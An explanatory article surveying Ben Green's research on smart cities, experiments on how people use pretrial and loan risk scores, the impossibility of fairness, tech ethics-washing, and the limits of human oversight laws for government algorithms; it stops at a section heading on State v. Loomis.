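# Ben Green's critiques of tech ethics, algorithmic fairness and human oversight of algorithms

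## From city data projects to experiments on risk scores, 2014–2021

Ben Green, an assistant professor at the University of Michigan who teaches information and public policy, studies what happens when governments use algorithms to make decisions about people. (He is not the number theorist Ben Green.) Much of his work concerns three safeguards that institutions offer when the public worries about an algorithm: a mathematical test of fairness, a code of ethics principles, and a human official with the final say. Green thinks these safeguards often make a harmful algorithm acceptable without making it safe. Throughout this work, he argues that an algorithm can pass every technical test its designers set and still do damage, because the damage depends on the institution that uses it and on what people there do with its output.

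Green came to this claim by building algorithms himself. He took a degree in mathematics and physics at Yale, according to his Ford School of Public Policy faculty page, *Ben Green*. In the summer after graduating he joined Data Science for Social Good, a fellowship then at the University of Chicago, and worked with the City of Memphis, Tennessee. Since 1970 the city's population had grown by 4% and its area by 55%, according to the fellowship's own account of the project, *Targeted Urban Investments to Improve Future Economic Outcomes*. Roughly the same number of residents therefore had to pay for a city about one and a half times as large. In *Mining Administrative Data to Spur Urban Revitalization*, Green, Caro and colleagues (2015) used the city's administrative records to look for ways to improve its distressed neighbourhoods, and their model predicted which properties needed investment.

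The project achieved little. Green told Hendrix (2026), in *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*, that the team struggled even to get decent data on the condition of each house. The website they built for the city stopped working soon after they handed it over because Memphis had no technical staff to maintain it. The city also could not afford to repair or demolish the houses the model identified, so the quality of the predictions hardly mattered.

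A second project, a model meant to help prevent shootings, ran into a different obstacle. In *Algorithmic Realism*, an essay about his book of the same name, Green (2026) recounts that police departments around the country were using similar systems to arrest people at risk of violence rather than to support them. "I couldn't optimize my way through these challenges," he writes. By then he was a doctoral student in applied mathematics at Harvard. He was there from 2014 to 2020, with a year as a data scientist for the City of Boston in 2016–2017, according to the slides of his talk, also titled *Algorithmic Realism*. He moved to Michigan as a postdoctoral fellow in 2020 and joined the faculty there in 2023.

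### Tech goggles and the "smart enough" city

Green published his first book, *The Smart Enough City*, in 2019, before finishing his doctorate. In it, he criticizes the "smart city", a vision popular with technology companies and mayors in which a city fixes its problems with sensors, apps and data. He calls the outlook behind that vision "tech goggles". In a talk covered in Michigan State University's *A smart enough city* (2022), he described this outlook as combining the beliefs that technology offers neutral and optimal solutions to social problems and that it is the main driver of social progress.

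The beliefs cause harm early, when someone defines the problem. In Apolitical's *How smart should a city be*, Green draws on the philosopher John Dewey's idea that the way people conceive a problem determines which solutions they consider and which they dismiss. A reviewer of the book for the magazine Spacing wrote that an app can get a pothole filled but cannot determine why a lower-income group is under-represented at the polls.

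In one case from the book, MIT researchers simulated self-driving cars crossing the intersection of Massachusetts and Columbus avenues in Boston's South End. The cars coordinate to pass through gaps in the cross traffic, so none of them stops at a light. "But there's one important thing missing," Green writes, in a passage quoted in Harvard Magazine's *Cities Too Smart for Their Own Good* (2019): "People." The simulation had no pedestrians or cyclists. To run such an intersection, Boston would have to give up the crosswalks, bike lanes and walkable shopping streets that make the South End attractive. CityLab's *These Futuristic Driverless Car Intersections Forgot About Pedestrians and Cyclists* (2015) had already made this complaint about a video of a signal-free intersection from MIT's Senseable City Lab.

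The World Economic Forum's *Could communicating vehicles replace traffic lights?* (2016) describes a mathematical study with MIT co-authors, which suggested that crossings of this kind could let twice as much traffic use the roads. But an engineer must first choose what to optimise, and here it is the flow of cars, which pedestrians reduce. Green told Harvard Magazine that there is "a great deal of hidden politics" in what people define as inefficient. Optimising a city can therefore make it less just, because the choice that harms some residents is built into a technical model and they never get to argue about it. Green finds a precedent in the 1920s and 1930s, when carmakers and engineers promoted "scientific" methods of speeding up traffic and so pushed pedestrians, cyclists and playing children off American streets. He sees the same pattern, with worse consequences, in policing software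 that sends officers to poor and minority neighbourhoods, where they then arrest residents for minor crimes.

The MIT researchers could fairly reply that a simulation isolates one mechanism in order to study it, and that a later version could add time for people to cross. But this wouldn't answer Green's main point, because someone would still have to decide how many seconds of a driver's time a pedestrian's wait is worth, and a model can't settle that. Still, the intersection was only simulated and harmed nobody, so the example is better evidence that efficiency involves a political choice than that cities are about to make the wrong one.

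Green still sees a role for technology in cities. In the last chapter of *The Smart Enough City* (MIT Press), he accepts the prediction by Dan Doctoroff, founder of the urban technology company Sidewalk Labs, that digital tools may change cities as much as the steam engine and the car did. In a talk that Harvard Law School reported under the same title, he explained that a "smart enough" city values technology but starts from a broader social and political vision and asks where technology can serve it. His model is Johnson County, Kansas, where officials used crime statistics and other data to extend social services to people at risk before they entered the criminal justice system, rather than to direct patrols as another county might have.

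### What people do with a risk score

Johnson County's example depends on what officials do with data once they have it, and Green studied this in his doctoral experiments. Most were based on court decisions. After an arrest in the United States, a court must decide whether to release the defendant until trial or keep them in jail. The judge weighs the defendant's liberty against the risk that they will miss their court date or commit a crime in the meantime. Many courts now give the judge a risk assessment, a statistical tool that scores how likely a person is to do something, such as miss a court date. A pretrial risk assessment typically uses a few facts, such as age, the charge and past arrests, and the judge is free to ignore it.

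Supporters hoped that such scores would make judges more accurate and less biased. Computer scientists had written a great deal about whether the scores were accurate and fair, but few had studied what judges did with them. The best evidence came from Kentucky, which has required pretrial scores since 2011. Its tool recommended immediate release without bail money for 90% of defendants, but the legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that the share actually released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back.

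In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Yiling Chen, a computer scientist at Harvard, cite her result as a reason to change what researchers measure. They study an algorithm by how it changes human decisions, not by its accuracy alone, and call this approach "algorithm-in-the-loop". The phrase reverses the familiar "human-in-the-loop", in which people label photographs or correct errors to improve a computer system.

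Earlier psychology research supported two conflicting predictions about what they would find. One was automation bias, in which people defer to an automated system and check it too little, so they overlook its errors or follow its advice despite contrary information. The other was algorithm aversion, in which people forgive mistakes by other people more readily than mistakes by algorithms, and may reject an algorithm's good advice.

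To create a realistic risk score, Green and Chen first trained a model on Justice Department records of 47,141 black and white felony defendants whom courts had released before trial. Of these defendants, 29.8% had missed court, been rearrested or both. The model used five facts about each defendant: age, type of offence, prior arrests, prior convictions and earlier failures to appear. Its AUC, a standard measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.67, about the same as that of commercial tools in American courts.

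They then recruited people through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the 554 who passed checks on attention and comprehension. Each participant read short profiles of 25 defendants, drawn from a pool of 500, and estimated in steps of ten percentage points the chance that each defendant would break the terms of release. A control group saw only the profiles, while the other participants also saw the model's scores. Because both groups judged the same 500 people, Green and Chen could compare the 13,850 predictions defendant by defendant.

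Participants earned more for better predictions, under the rule

reward = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms and 0 if not. For a defendant who kept to them, a prediction of 0% earns 1, a prediction of 50% earns 0.75, and a prediction of 100% earns nothing. Green and Chen also counted false positives, meaning defendants who kept to the terms but whose predicted risk put them on the wrong side of a 50% cut-off.

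| Who made the prediction | Average reward | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People without the score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The algorithm alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

Seeing the score improved people's predictions, but they lost part of that gain by departing from it. Only 23.7% of those who saw the score earned more than the algorithm did on the same cases, and the ten participants who reported copying it did best of all. The algorithm was only a modest predictor, however, and the differences in earnings were small. Answering 50% every time would have earned 0.75, nearly the same as the unaided group earned, and answering 30% every time would have earned about 0.79 if the 500 defendants broke the terms as often as the full population did.

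To see how far the score moved people, Green and Chen defined its influence on the predictions about each defendant as

I = (t − c) / (r − c)

where c is the average prediction without the score, t the average prediction with it, and r the score itself. Suppose unaided participants put a defendant's risk at 0.40 on average, the score is 0.60, and participants who see the score average 0.52. Then I = 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6, meaning that people moved three-fifths of the way towards the score. An influence of 0 means that they ignored it, and 1 that they adopted it. The average in the experiment was 0.61, so participants gave the score somewhat more weight than their own judgment.

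Within that average, the score's influence differed by race when the score was higher than the participant's unaided guess. Its influence was then 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. When the score was lower, it had the same influence for both groups. Participants also went above the score more often for black defendants (30% of predictions) than for white ones (22%). Green and Chen called these patterns "disparate interactions". Part of the cause seems to be that participants counted criminal records twice. They raised their estimates for people with long records, although the score already took the record into account, and black defendants in the data had longer records on average.

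The effect is small in absolute terms. When the score was higher than the unaided guess, seeing it raised predictions by about 7.5 percentage points for black defendants and 6.3 for white ones. That difference fell just short of statistical significance on the main test, but was significant when Green and Chen analysed individual predictions instead of averages. A gap of one point would matter across thousands of hearings, though it would be hard to notice in any single one.

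The other finding bears more directly on the hope that judges will catch an algorithm's mistakes. By chance, the algorithm did well on some participants' cases and badly on others', but participants' ratings of its accuracy bore no relation to how well it had done. Their ratings of its fairness were no better, and those who were more confident in their own predictions tended to make worse ones. They could judge fairly well how much the score had influenced them. They had little to go on, however, since they each saw only 25 cases and did not learn how any of them turned out.

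### Changing how people see the score

Later in 2019, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen tested whether the way risk assessments were presented could be to blame. They had 1,156 participants on the pretrial task and 732 on a second task, predicting whether borrowers would default on loans. They began with three principles for people using an algorithm. People should predict more accurately with the algorithm than without it (accuracy), know how good it is and rely on it accordingly (reliability), and respond to it without bias by race or other sensitive traits (fairness).

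There were six conditions. One group saw no score and another saw the plain score. The other four saw the score with a twist:

- the form came already filled in with the algorithm's answer;
- participants made their own prediction first, then saw the score and could revise;
- the score came with a list of the factors that had pushed it up or down;
- participants learned the true outcome after each case.

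Having participants make their own guess before seeing the algorithm's score worked best. In the pretrial task, this closed 60% of the gap between unaided people and the algorithm, compared with 46% when participants were simply shown the score. On loans, the figures were 82% and 68%. Guessing first also cut the racial gap in the score's influence by about four-fifths. Part of the benefit came from practice, since even before these participants saw the score for a case, their guesses were better than those of people who never saw any scores.

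Explanations, which many reformers recommend, did not improve performance. Feedback made performance worse, and in the pretrial task it eliminated nearly all the benefit of having a score. Green and Chen attributed this to a misunderstanding among participants, many of whom began predicting 0% or 100% after the first case because each outcome was either yes or no. The reward rule penalizes such overconfidence.

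No condition satisfied the reliability principle. Participants could not judge the algorithm's accuracy under any condition, even when they saw every outcome, which weakens the explanation that people in the first experiment had lacked information. In only one of ten combinations of task and presentation did they rely on the score more when it was closer to the truth. Summing up both experiments in *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2020) warned of "an empty cycle of oversight" in which institutions bring in algorithms to correct human judgment, then ask the same humans to correct the algorithms. Green later developed this concern into an argument against laws that rely on human oversight.

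### From predictions to decisions

Both 2019 experiments asked participants for predictions, but judges also have to make decisions. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, divided the task into two steps. An official first estimates the risk, then weighs it against other goals, such as a defendant's liberty or a poor family's need for a loan. Supporters of risk assessments assume that a score improves the estimate without changing how officials weigh it. Green and Chen suspected that showing people a risk score would make them give risk more weight.

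The suspicion is hard to test because asking people how risky someone seems would draw their attention to risk. The experiment therefore had some of its 2,140 online participants make only predictions and others make only decisions, and some people in each group saw a risk score. The average prediction about a person served as an estimate of the risk that the decision-makers perceived. The experiment covered two settings, pretrial detention and government loans for home improvement.

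In the loans setting, average perceived risk fell from 38.5% to 24.3% when people saw the score, but they rejected about the same share of applicants, 22.1% without the score and 23.1% with it. They had become more cautious at any given level of perceived risk. An applicant with a perceived risk of 30% had an estimated 8.7% chance of rejection without the score and 18.8% with it. In the pretrial setting, the score made decisions more sensitive to risk, with less detention for defendants who seemed safe and more for those who seemed dangerous. Participants did not seem to notice that they were deciding differently.

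Green and Chen report that this shift raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 percentage points and cut government aid by 8.3 points. Both figures come from simulations that compare participants' behaviour with a hypothetical in which the score improved predictions and changed nothing else. The gap between black and white detention rates was 7.5 points, compared with 5.6 in the hypothetical, and loan rejections were 23.2%, compared with 14.9%. The observed effect on detention looks milder, because the rate fell from 44.5% to 42.1% when participants saw the score. It fell for both races, though by more for white defendants. The loans result is the stronger of the two, because the change in attitude cancelled the entire benefit of better predictions.

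### How far the experiments reach

None of the participants was a judge or a loan officer. Judges know more about pretrial risk than people recruited online, and they may resist advice more. Green and Chen cite a survey in which fewer than 10% of judges thought a statistical tool could predict better than they could. If judges do resist more, participants may have given the score more weight than it gets in court. The racial effects could be larger in court, since judges see a defendant's face and name, while participants read only one word about race in a profile. Field evidence is mixed. Green and Chen cite studies by Alex Albright in Kentucky and Bo Cowgill in Broward County, Florida, which found that judges responded to scores in ways that disadvantaged black defendants. Stevenson's Kentucky study found no effect on racial disparities.

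The tasks also left out much of what happens in court. A session lasted about twenty minutes, the answers did not affect whether anyone went to jail, and no lawyer argued the other side. Green and Chen treated accuracy as the goal in their 2019 experiments, although the law also requires other things, including a defendant's right to hear and challenge the claims against them. They acknowledge this, and present the experiments as an inexpensive way to find problems before a government adopts a tool, to be followed by studies of the officials who would use it.

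Some of Green and Chen's results also support using risk assessments. In the first experiment, people who saw the score made more accurate predictions and fewer false positives than people who did not, for both black and white defendants. A court that cared only about accuracy would therefore have a reason to give judges the score rather than have them decide without it.

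## Fairness metrics and tech ethics, 2018–2022

Supporters of risk assessments promised courts fairness as well as accuracy, and by the mid-2010s computer scientists had developed mathematical definitions of fairness. In an early critique, *The Myth in the Methodology* (2018), Green and Lily Hu, a fellow doctoral student at Harvard, argued that statistical metrics could not settle the political and ethical questions that arise when governments use algorithms. His fuller argument starts from a dispute over one risk assessment and the theorem that resulted from it.

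### The impossibility of fairness

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment that courts in Broward County, Florida, used for pretrial defendants. Among defendants who were not rearrested within two years, black defendants were 1.9 times as likely as white defendants to have been wrongly labelled "high risk". Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that black and white defendants with that label were about equally likely to reoffend. Green (2021) explains in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that the two sides were using different definitions of fairness.

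ProPublica's definition, called separation, requires every group to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, so that a person who will not reoffend is equally likely to be wrongly labeled high risk in any group. Northpointe's, called sufficiency, requires people with the same label to reoffend at the same rate in every group, so that "high risk" means the same thing for everyone. Both requirements sound fair, but Alexandra Chouldechova, Jon Kleinberg and other researchers soon proved that an imperfect score cannot meet both if the groups reoffend at different rates.

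For example, suppose a score flags likely reoffenders in two groups of 3,000 people each. The share of people who will reoffend, called the base rate, is half in group A and a fifth in group B. In both groups, the score flags 70% of future reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend (its precision).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 1,500 | 600 |
| Will reoffend and flagged (70%) | 1,050 | 420 |
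| Everyone flagged (60% of them correctly) | 1,750 | 700 |
| Flagged by mistake | 700 | 280 |
| Will not reoffend | 1,500 | 2,400 |
| False positive rate | 46.7% | 11.7% |

A harmless person in group A is four times as likely to get the "high risk" label as a harmless person in group B, although the score is equally precise in both groups. In general,

false positive rate = t × b/(1 − b) × (1 − p)/p

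where t is the share of true cases caught, b the base rate and p the precision. If t and p are the same in both groups, any difference in b must show up in the false positive rate.

An agency could force group A's false positive rate down to 11.7%, but at the same precision, the score would then catch only 17.5% of the group's future reoffenders. If the score still caught 70%, then 86% of the people it flagged in group A would reoffend, compared with 60% in group B, so the label would no longer mean the same thing for both groups. The conflict disappears only if the score is never wrong or the base rates are equal, and both are very rare. A judge who sorts defendants by instinct faces the same conflict without seeing the numbers.

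### Beyond the decision point

Green asks what would happen if the score were never wrong. It would satisfy both definitions of fairness, but it would also flag a larger share of black defendants than white ones, and courts would jail more of them before trial. Green attributes this gap only partly to biased arrest data. He accepts that black Americans are, on average, at higher risk of committing crimes, which he attributes to past and present discrimination. A court that acted on the perfect score would punish people for conditions that society had imposed on them, and its decisions would still pass every fairness test.

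Green uses the term "formal algorithmic fairness" for the approach that judges fairness by the mathematical properties of an algorithm's decisions at a single decision point. This approach leaves out why defendants come to court with different levels of risk and what the court does to those it considers risky.

Green had already used the perfect score in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments* (2020), but there he still treated equal error rates as an expression of "substantive" equality, which concerns outcomes for groups. In the later article he finds both metrics inadequate. The later view is more consistent, since a perfect score has equal error rates and still leads to more black defendants being jailed.

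Green's alternative, substantive algorithmic fairness, judges an algorithm by whether it helps reduce the social inequality behind the decision. It draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and the legal scholars Martha Minow and Joseph Fishkin, who had studied similar dilemmas about equality. In college admissions, for example, a college that holds everyone to one standard passes on the inequalities of the school system, but one that makes allowances starts a bitter fight over a limited number of places. Green describes two responses to this dilemma. The relational response is to improve the schools, so that black and white applicants arrive with similar results. The structural response is to make a good life possible without a degree, so that rejection does less harm.

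The method has three steps when applied to algorithms. Reformers first ask whether the disparity in the data reflects a social hierarchy and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If neither is true, the ordinary metrics are enough. Otherwise, reformers second look for relational and structural reforms, and third ask whether an algorithm could help with any of them.

For pretrial release, Green answers yes to both of the opening questions. The relational response would reduce the risk itself through education, welfare and affordable housing, and would decriminalise behaviour that lawmakers criminalised to control minorities. The structural response would reduce the harm of being judged "high risk". Courts could detain fewer people regardless of their scores, or offer them support instead of detention. Algorithms would have a smaller role here, such as finding people who qualify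 for help or speeding up the clearing of old criminal records. Several states already use them for this second purpose.

The theorem still holds wherever base rates differ, and Green doesn't deny it. He argues that it looks like a limit on justice only to someone who assumes that nothing except the score can change. This is a good reply to the researchers he quotes as concluding that "total fairness cannot be achieved", but it is less useful to a court that has a full list of defendants to deal with now.

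Defenders of metrics can argue that an agency must set its threshold somewhere today and should know whom its choice will harm. Kleinberg and his co-authors, whom Green quotes, value algorithms because they "let us precisely quantify tradeoffs among society's different goals". Green can answer that the agency has options besides setting a threshold. Several jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and observed no increase in reoffending. But someone still has to decide which people charged with violent crimes to hold, and Green offers little guidance on where to draw the line while the larger reforms are pending.

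### Why a fair score may not bring reform

In *The False Promise of Risk Assessments*, Green doubts that courts will use risk scores as their designers intended. Supporters expected the scores to replace biased discretion with objective judgment and so reduce the number of people in jail. Green argues that the scores only shift discretion to other people and other moments.

Defining risk involves discretion. A pretrial score counts the crimes that a released person might commit but not the harm that jail does to them, such as a higher chance of conviction and more trouble finding work, so release always looks like the dangerous option. Officials also use discretion when they enter answers. In 2016 a New York prisoner with no infractions in ten years was denied parole after a coordinator answered "yes" to a question about notable disciplinary issues.

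Officials also choose the thresholds and can change them. In some tools, the highest risk category covers people with a rearrest rate as low as 3.8%. In New Jersey, after several defendants released on gun charges were rearrested, the attorney general's office pressed the courts to make the tool recommend detention for everyone facing those charges, whatever their predicted risk. In 2017, US immigration authorities altered their tool to recommend detention in every case. In Cook County, Illinois, judges overrode the tool 85% of the time and released far fewer people than it recommended.

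Green concludes that risk assessments are "indeterminate", meaning that adopting one does not determine its effects. He compares them with the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, in which Congress tried to reduce racial disparities by limiting judges' discretion. The new guidelines shifted much of that discretion to prosecutors, and both imprisonment and the disparities grew.

Green also objects that risk scores treat risk as a fact about an individual, which points officials towards intervening with that person instead of improving housing or health care for a whole population. Scores can also become outdated. When courts began sending text messages to remind defendants of their hearings, more of them turned up, but scores built on older data still overestimated the risk that defendants would miss them. He also argues that scores make detention look legitimate. The Supreme Court approved jailing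 defendants for their predicted dangerousness only in 1987, and reformers who debate how to choose the right people to detain are no longer questioning the practice itself.

The evidence that discretion shifts is strong, and much of it comes from real courts. The claim about legitimacy is harder to test, and Green supports it mainly with historical parallels. If a tool's effects are indeterminate and depend on local politics, it might also reduce detention where officials want that. Green also adopts a high standard from the prison abolition movement, that a reform should reduce society's reliance on incarceration. Someone who only wants fewer mistaken detentions could accept his evidence about discretion and still prefer judges to have a risk score, especially since participants in his own experiments made fewer false positives with one.

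### Formalism in law and in computing

Green and the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argue that well-meaning computer scientists keep proposing remedies of this kind because of the way they learn to think. Their article *Algorithmic Realism* (2020), whose title Green reused for his 2026 book, compares computer science with American law a century earlier.

From about 1860 to the First World War, American judges practised what critics later called legal formalism. They treated law as a science and tried to deduce each decision from general principles. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on working hours because it interfered with people's liberty to make contracts. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented, writing that "General propositions do not decide concrete cases." The legal realists who followed him argued that "liberty" could support several rulings, so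 a judge who picked one was making policy. They wanted judges to consider how their rulings affected people. An employee who must take the job or go hungry gains little from freedom of contract. Formal reasoning survived, but lawyers also learned to argue about consequences.

Green and Viljoen find the same habits in computing and call them algorithmic formalism. Its practitioners regard themselves and their tools as neutral. They consider only what they can express mathematically. One paper, for example, describes the rate of reoffending as a "constraint" over which its author has no direct control. They also assume that an algorithm suits almost any problem. When research showed that facial analysis systems worked worst on dark-skinned women, the main response was to make the systems more accurate, in one case by seeking out homeless people of colour to photograph. Few asked whether more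 accurate facial recognition was good for those people.

Algorithmic realism means judging and designing algorithms by their effects in the world. Realists admit their political commitments, draw on other disciplines, and study the setting before deciding whether to build anything. One author had tried this while working as a data scientist for a city ambulance service that wanted faster response times. The obvious project was an algorithm to dispatch ambulances more efficiently, but the data showed that crews spent much of their time on calls about homelessness, mental illness and addiction, where people needed social services more than emergency medicine. The city created a unit of specially trained medics to connect these callers with services, and used the call data to decide where and when the unit would work.

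The case is attractive, though the article gives no figures for response times afterwards. It also depended on a client willing to accept an answer other than the one requested. The legal realists had an advantage because a judge who changes their mind about the law can change the ruling, while a programmer usually answers to an employer. Green and Viljoen concede that their approach may do little about algorithms used by authoritarian governments or exploitative businesses.

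### Neutrality and "social good"

Many data scientists would rather not have political commitments at work. In *Data Science as Political Action*, Green (2018) answers three defences of this position he often hears from them.

One argument Green answers is "I'm just an engineer." When critics raised the possible effects on minority communities of a paper on classifying crimes as gang-related, its senior author used a version of this argument, "It's basic research." Green replies that a technical design can settle who gets what, much as a law does. Because engineers are unelected, he doesn't conclude that they should have more power.

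Green also disputes the argument "Our job isn't to take political stances." He considers accepting the usual definition of a problem a political stance in itself. For example, a developer of predictive policing software who adopts the police's categories accepts a view of which thefts matter. Such software concentrates on crimes that police pursue, such as burglary, and leaves out wage theft, in which employers withhold pay they owe, because police rarely enforce the law against it. Yet Green cites an estimate that wage theft takes more money than all other kinds of theft combined.

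Green answers the most sophisticated defence, that the perfect should not be the enemy of the good, by arguing that data scientists have no clear idea of either. In the name of "social good", some build tools to hold police accountable while others help police classify gang crime, and these goals seem hard to reconcile within one movement.

He made the case again in *"Good" Isn't Good Enough*, a talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2019), where he compared the field's strategy to a "greedy algorithm", which always takes the step that brings the biggest immediate gain. This works on simple problems, but on hard ones the algorithm can get stuck at a mediocre solution because reaching a better one would first require making things worse. He argued that a project therefore needs a stated view of a good society and an account of how the project leads towards it. Green borrowed a distinction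 from the philosopher André Gorz, for whom a "reformist" reform accepts the limits of the present system and a "non-reformist" one starts from what people need. Replacing cash bail with a risk assessment is reformist, because it improves how courts choose whom to detain. A non-reformist reform would end both cash bail and pretrial detention, so that courts no longer make that choice.

In a later version of the paper, Green adds that the Pretrial Justice Institute, which had long championed risk assessments, announced in February 2020 that they could no longer be part of its solution. He cites this as a sign that reformers were recognizing the false promise of risk assessments. But it also weakens his claim that these tools make deeper reform harder, since the institute changed its mind even after years of promoting them.

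One obvious objection is that Green doesn't settle whose idea of justice should guide data scientists. He says that they need not share a single political vision, but he also wants the field to adopt "a politics of social justice", and these positions can conflict. A data scientist who openly believes that stricter policing protects poor neighbourhoods meets his demand for candour but not his demand for a politics of social justice. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green accepts that people will always dispute what justice means, and proposes that disadvantaged communities have a significant say in identifying the hierarchies at issue. This helps determine who should be heard, but members of a community may themselves disagree about police and jails. Green offers no procedure for settling such disagreements, so his case against neutrality is stronger than his case for any particular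 replacement.

### Ethics-washing and the contest over "ethics"

Companies, universities and governments mostly responded to the scandals of the late 2010s with ethics rather than politics. In a sample of 36 prominent statements of AI principles, two dated from 2014 and sixteen from 2018. Green (2021) sets out critics' objections to this response in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, the introduction to a special issue of the *Journal of Social Computing*.

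Critics charged that tech ethics principles were vague and toothless. Almost everyone can support "fairness" without agreeing on what it requires, and the companies' ethics boards had no power to veto a project. An earlier experiment, which Green cites in *Data Science as Political Action*, found that showing software engineers a professional code of ethics had no effect on their behaviour, though the study was small.

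Critics also objected to the focus on individual engineers and their design choices. Engineers rarely set a company's strategy, and those who protest often resign or are replaced. Better design also doesn't change a company's business model, even when the harm comes from collecting huge amounts of personal data. Finally, ethics work inside a company had to serve its interests. Researchers found that ethics staff in Silicon Valley were under pressure to tie their principles to sources of revenue.

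Together, these faults make possible ethics-washing, the use of ethical language to look responsible and avoid binding rules. Green's main company example is Google, which employed Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell to lead its Ethical AI team and advertised its concern for ethics. When they and several colleagues wrote a paper on the harms and limits of large language models, which were central to Google's business, the company tried to make them retract it, saying it ignored recent technical improvements. Both women then lost their jobs, though Google described Gebru's departure as a resignation. Journalists later found that Google had told other researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" about its products.

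The case shows how little authority an ethics team has when its findings threaten revenue. It is weaker evidence about motive, because a company might set up such a team sincerely and turn against it only when money is at stake. Green relies more on insiders for the claim that companies use ethics to hold off regulation. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger served on the European Commission's expert group on AI, which had four ethicists among its 52 members. He was asked to draft "red lines" that AI should never cross, and he reported that industry representatives had them removed. Even so, the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, a binding law that would prohibit some uses of AI. Ethics guidelines therefore did not prevent legislation in Europe, even if companies hoped they would.

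Green calls ethics "a terrain of contestation", where people dispute what "ethics" means and who gets to define it. The word can refer to moral justice, corporate values, legal risk or compliance with rules, and companies benefit when the public confuses these meanings. He wants people to judge each ethics programme as they would judge a technology, by who controls it and what it changes. He thinks moral philosophers should take care that their defence of ethics doesn't lend respectability to corporate checklists, and that critics should contest how companies define ethics instead of giving up on it.

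Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar writing in the same special issue, worried more about the critics. She warned against "ethics bashing", which is dismissing moral philosophy because companies have abused its vocabulary. She sees ethics as a way of asking which policies are right, including whether a company should regulate itself at all. Green, who thanks her in his article for her comments, agrees that critics need moral philosophy. Critics who say Google was wrong to suppress its own researchers' criticism are making an ethical claim.

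## The case against relying on human oversight, 2021 onward

An agency that has tested its algorithm for fairness and signed ethics principles can also promise that a person will make the final decision. Green and Amba Kak, a technology policy researcher, attacked this promise in Slate in June 2021. The AI Now Institute (2021) described their article as a challenge to the "global convergence toward policies requiring human oversight of AI". In a passage in the Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm*, Green criticises policymakers and companies who want a "regulatory fix" and present even "meaningful" human involvement as an antidote.

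He gave the full argument in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment when an algorithm makes a specific prediction or decision, such as a judge deciding whether to follow a risk score, so a public task force that reviews a city's algorithms would not count.

Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty-three are laws or bills, eight are official guidance, and ten are manuals, policies and court rulings on American risk assessments in criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. The best known is Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a significant decision "based solely on automated processing". Another fourteen documents stress human discretion.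 Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency's choice is likely to have a high impact.

The remaining seven require "meaningful" human input. Washington State, for example, lets its agencies use facial recognition in high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review". None of the seven defines "meaningful", but Green finds three conditions across them. The reviewer must be able to override the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on the algorithm's answer.

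### Why reviewers miss errors

Green argues that the restrictions on solely automated decisions cover few of the systems that worry people, because an official already has the final say in courts and child welfare offices. An agency that automates a decision can get around the restriction by having an employee rubber-stamp the result. Many of these laws also let people ask for human review afterwards, but that helps only those who know about the right and can pursue it, and the decision may already have hurt them.

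Officials with real discretion sometimes trust algorithms when they shouldn't and sometimes override them when they shouldn't. London police who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override risk scores, but they tend to do it to detain people, as in Cook County, and often to the disadvantage of black defendants. Green also cites his experiments with Chen, in which participants could not tell how accurate a score was.

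Green also does not think that the conditions for "meaningful" oversight solve the problem. Most judges can already override a score. Several guidance documents recommend explanations and transparency to help reviewers understand a tool, but Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more, in one study even when the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. In another study, transparency about a model made people less able to detect and correct its errors. Telling reviewers to think for themselves does not help much either, since automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to check the system.

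Green traces these failures to the "empty cycle" he and Chen had described, in which staff check the algorithm brought in to correct their decisions. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described this as one of the "ironies of automation" in 1983. Hindi (2025), writing in *Green*, quotes Green as saying that people are not very good at making the predictions themselves, "so why would they be good at evaluating them?" One possible answer is that a reviewer may have information about the case that the algorithm lacks.

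### Who takes the blame

Green also thinks ineffective oversight is itself harmful, because a law that permits an algorithm as long as a person reviews it draws attention away from whether the agency should use the algorithm at all. European and British data protection bodies warn in their guidance that a decision may count as solely automated if staff agree with the system too often. If an algorithm needs that many corrections, Green thinks the agency should improve or abandon it.

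Human review also gives the institution someone to blame. Detroit police arrested a black man because of a clearly wrong facial recognition match, in what Green calls the first known case of its kind in the United States. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers. The police chief told *60 Minutes* that "sloppy" investigative work, not the technology, was at fault. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

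The chief had a point, because officers who treated the match as a weak lead and investigated properly would probably not have made the arrest. But he also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, so the department was counting on its officers to reject almost every match. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the officers, since they chose a poorly tested tool, known to be less accurate on black faces, for the American city with the largest share of black residents. An article in JOLT Digest makes a related legal argument that regulators turn a person into a "liability sponge" by requiring them to do a task people cannot do reliably.

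The Detroit case is good evidence about blame. It is weaker evidence that human review makes governments more willing to adopt bad tools, because the department might have bought the system anyway. Green's better example for that claim is a court that allowed a risk assessment on the condition that judges kept their discretion.

### The dilemma in *State v. Loomis*

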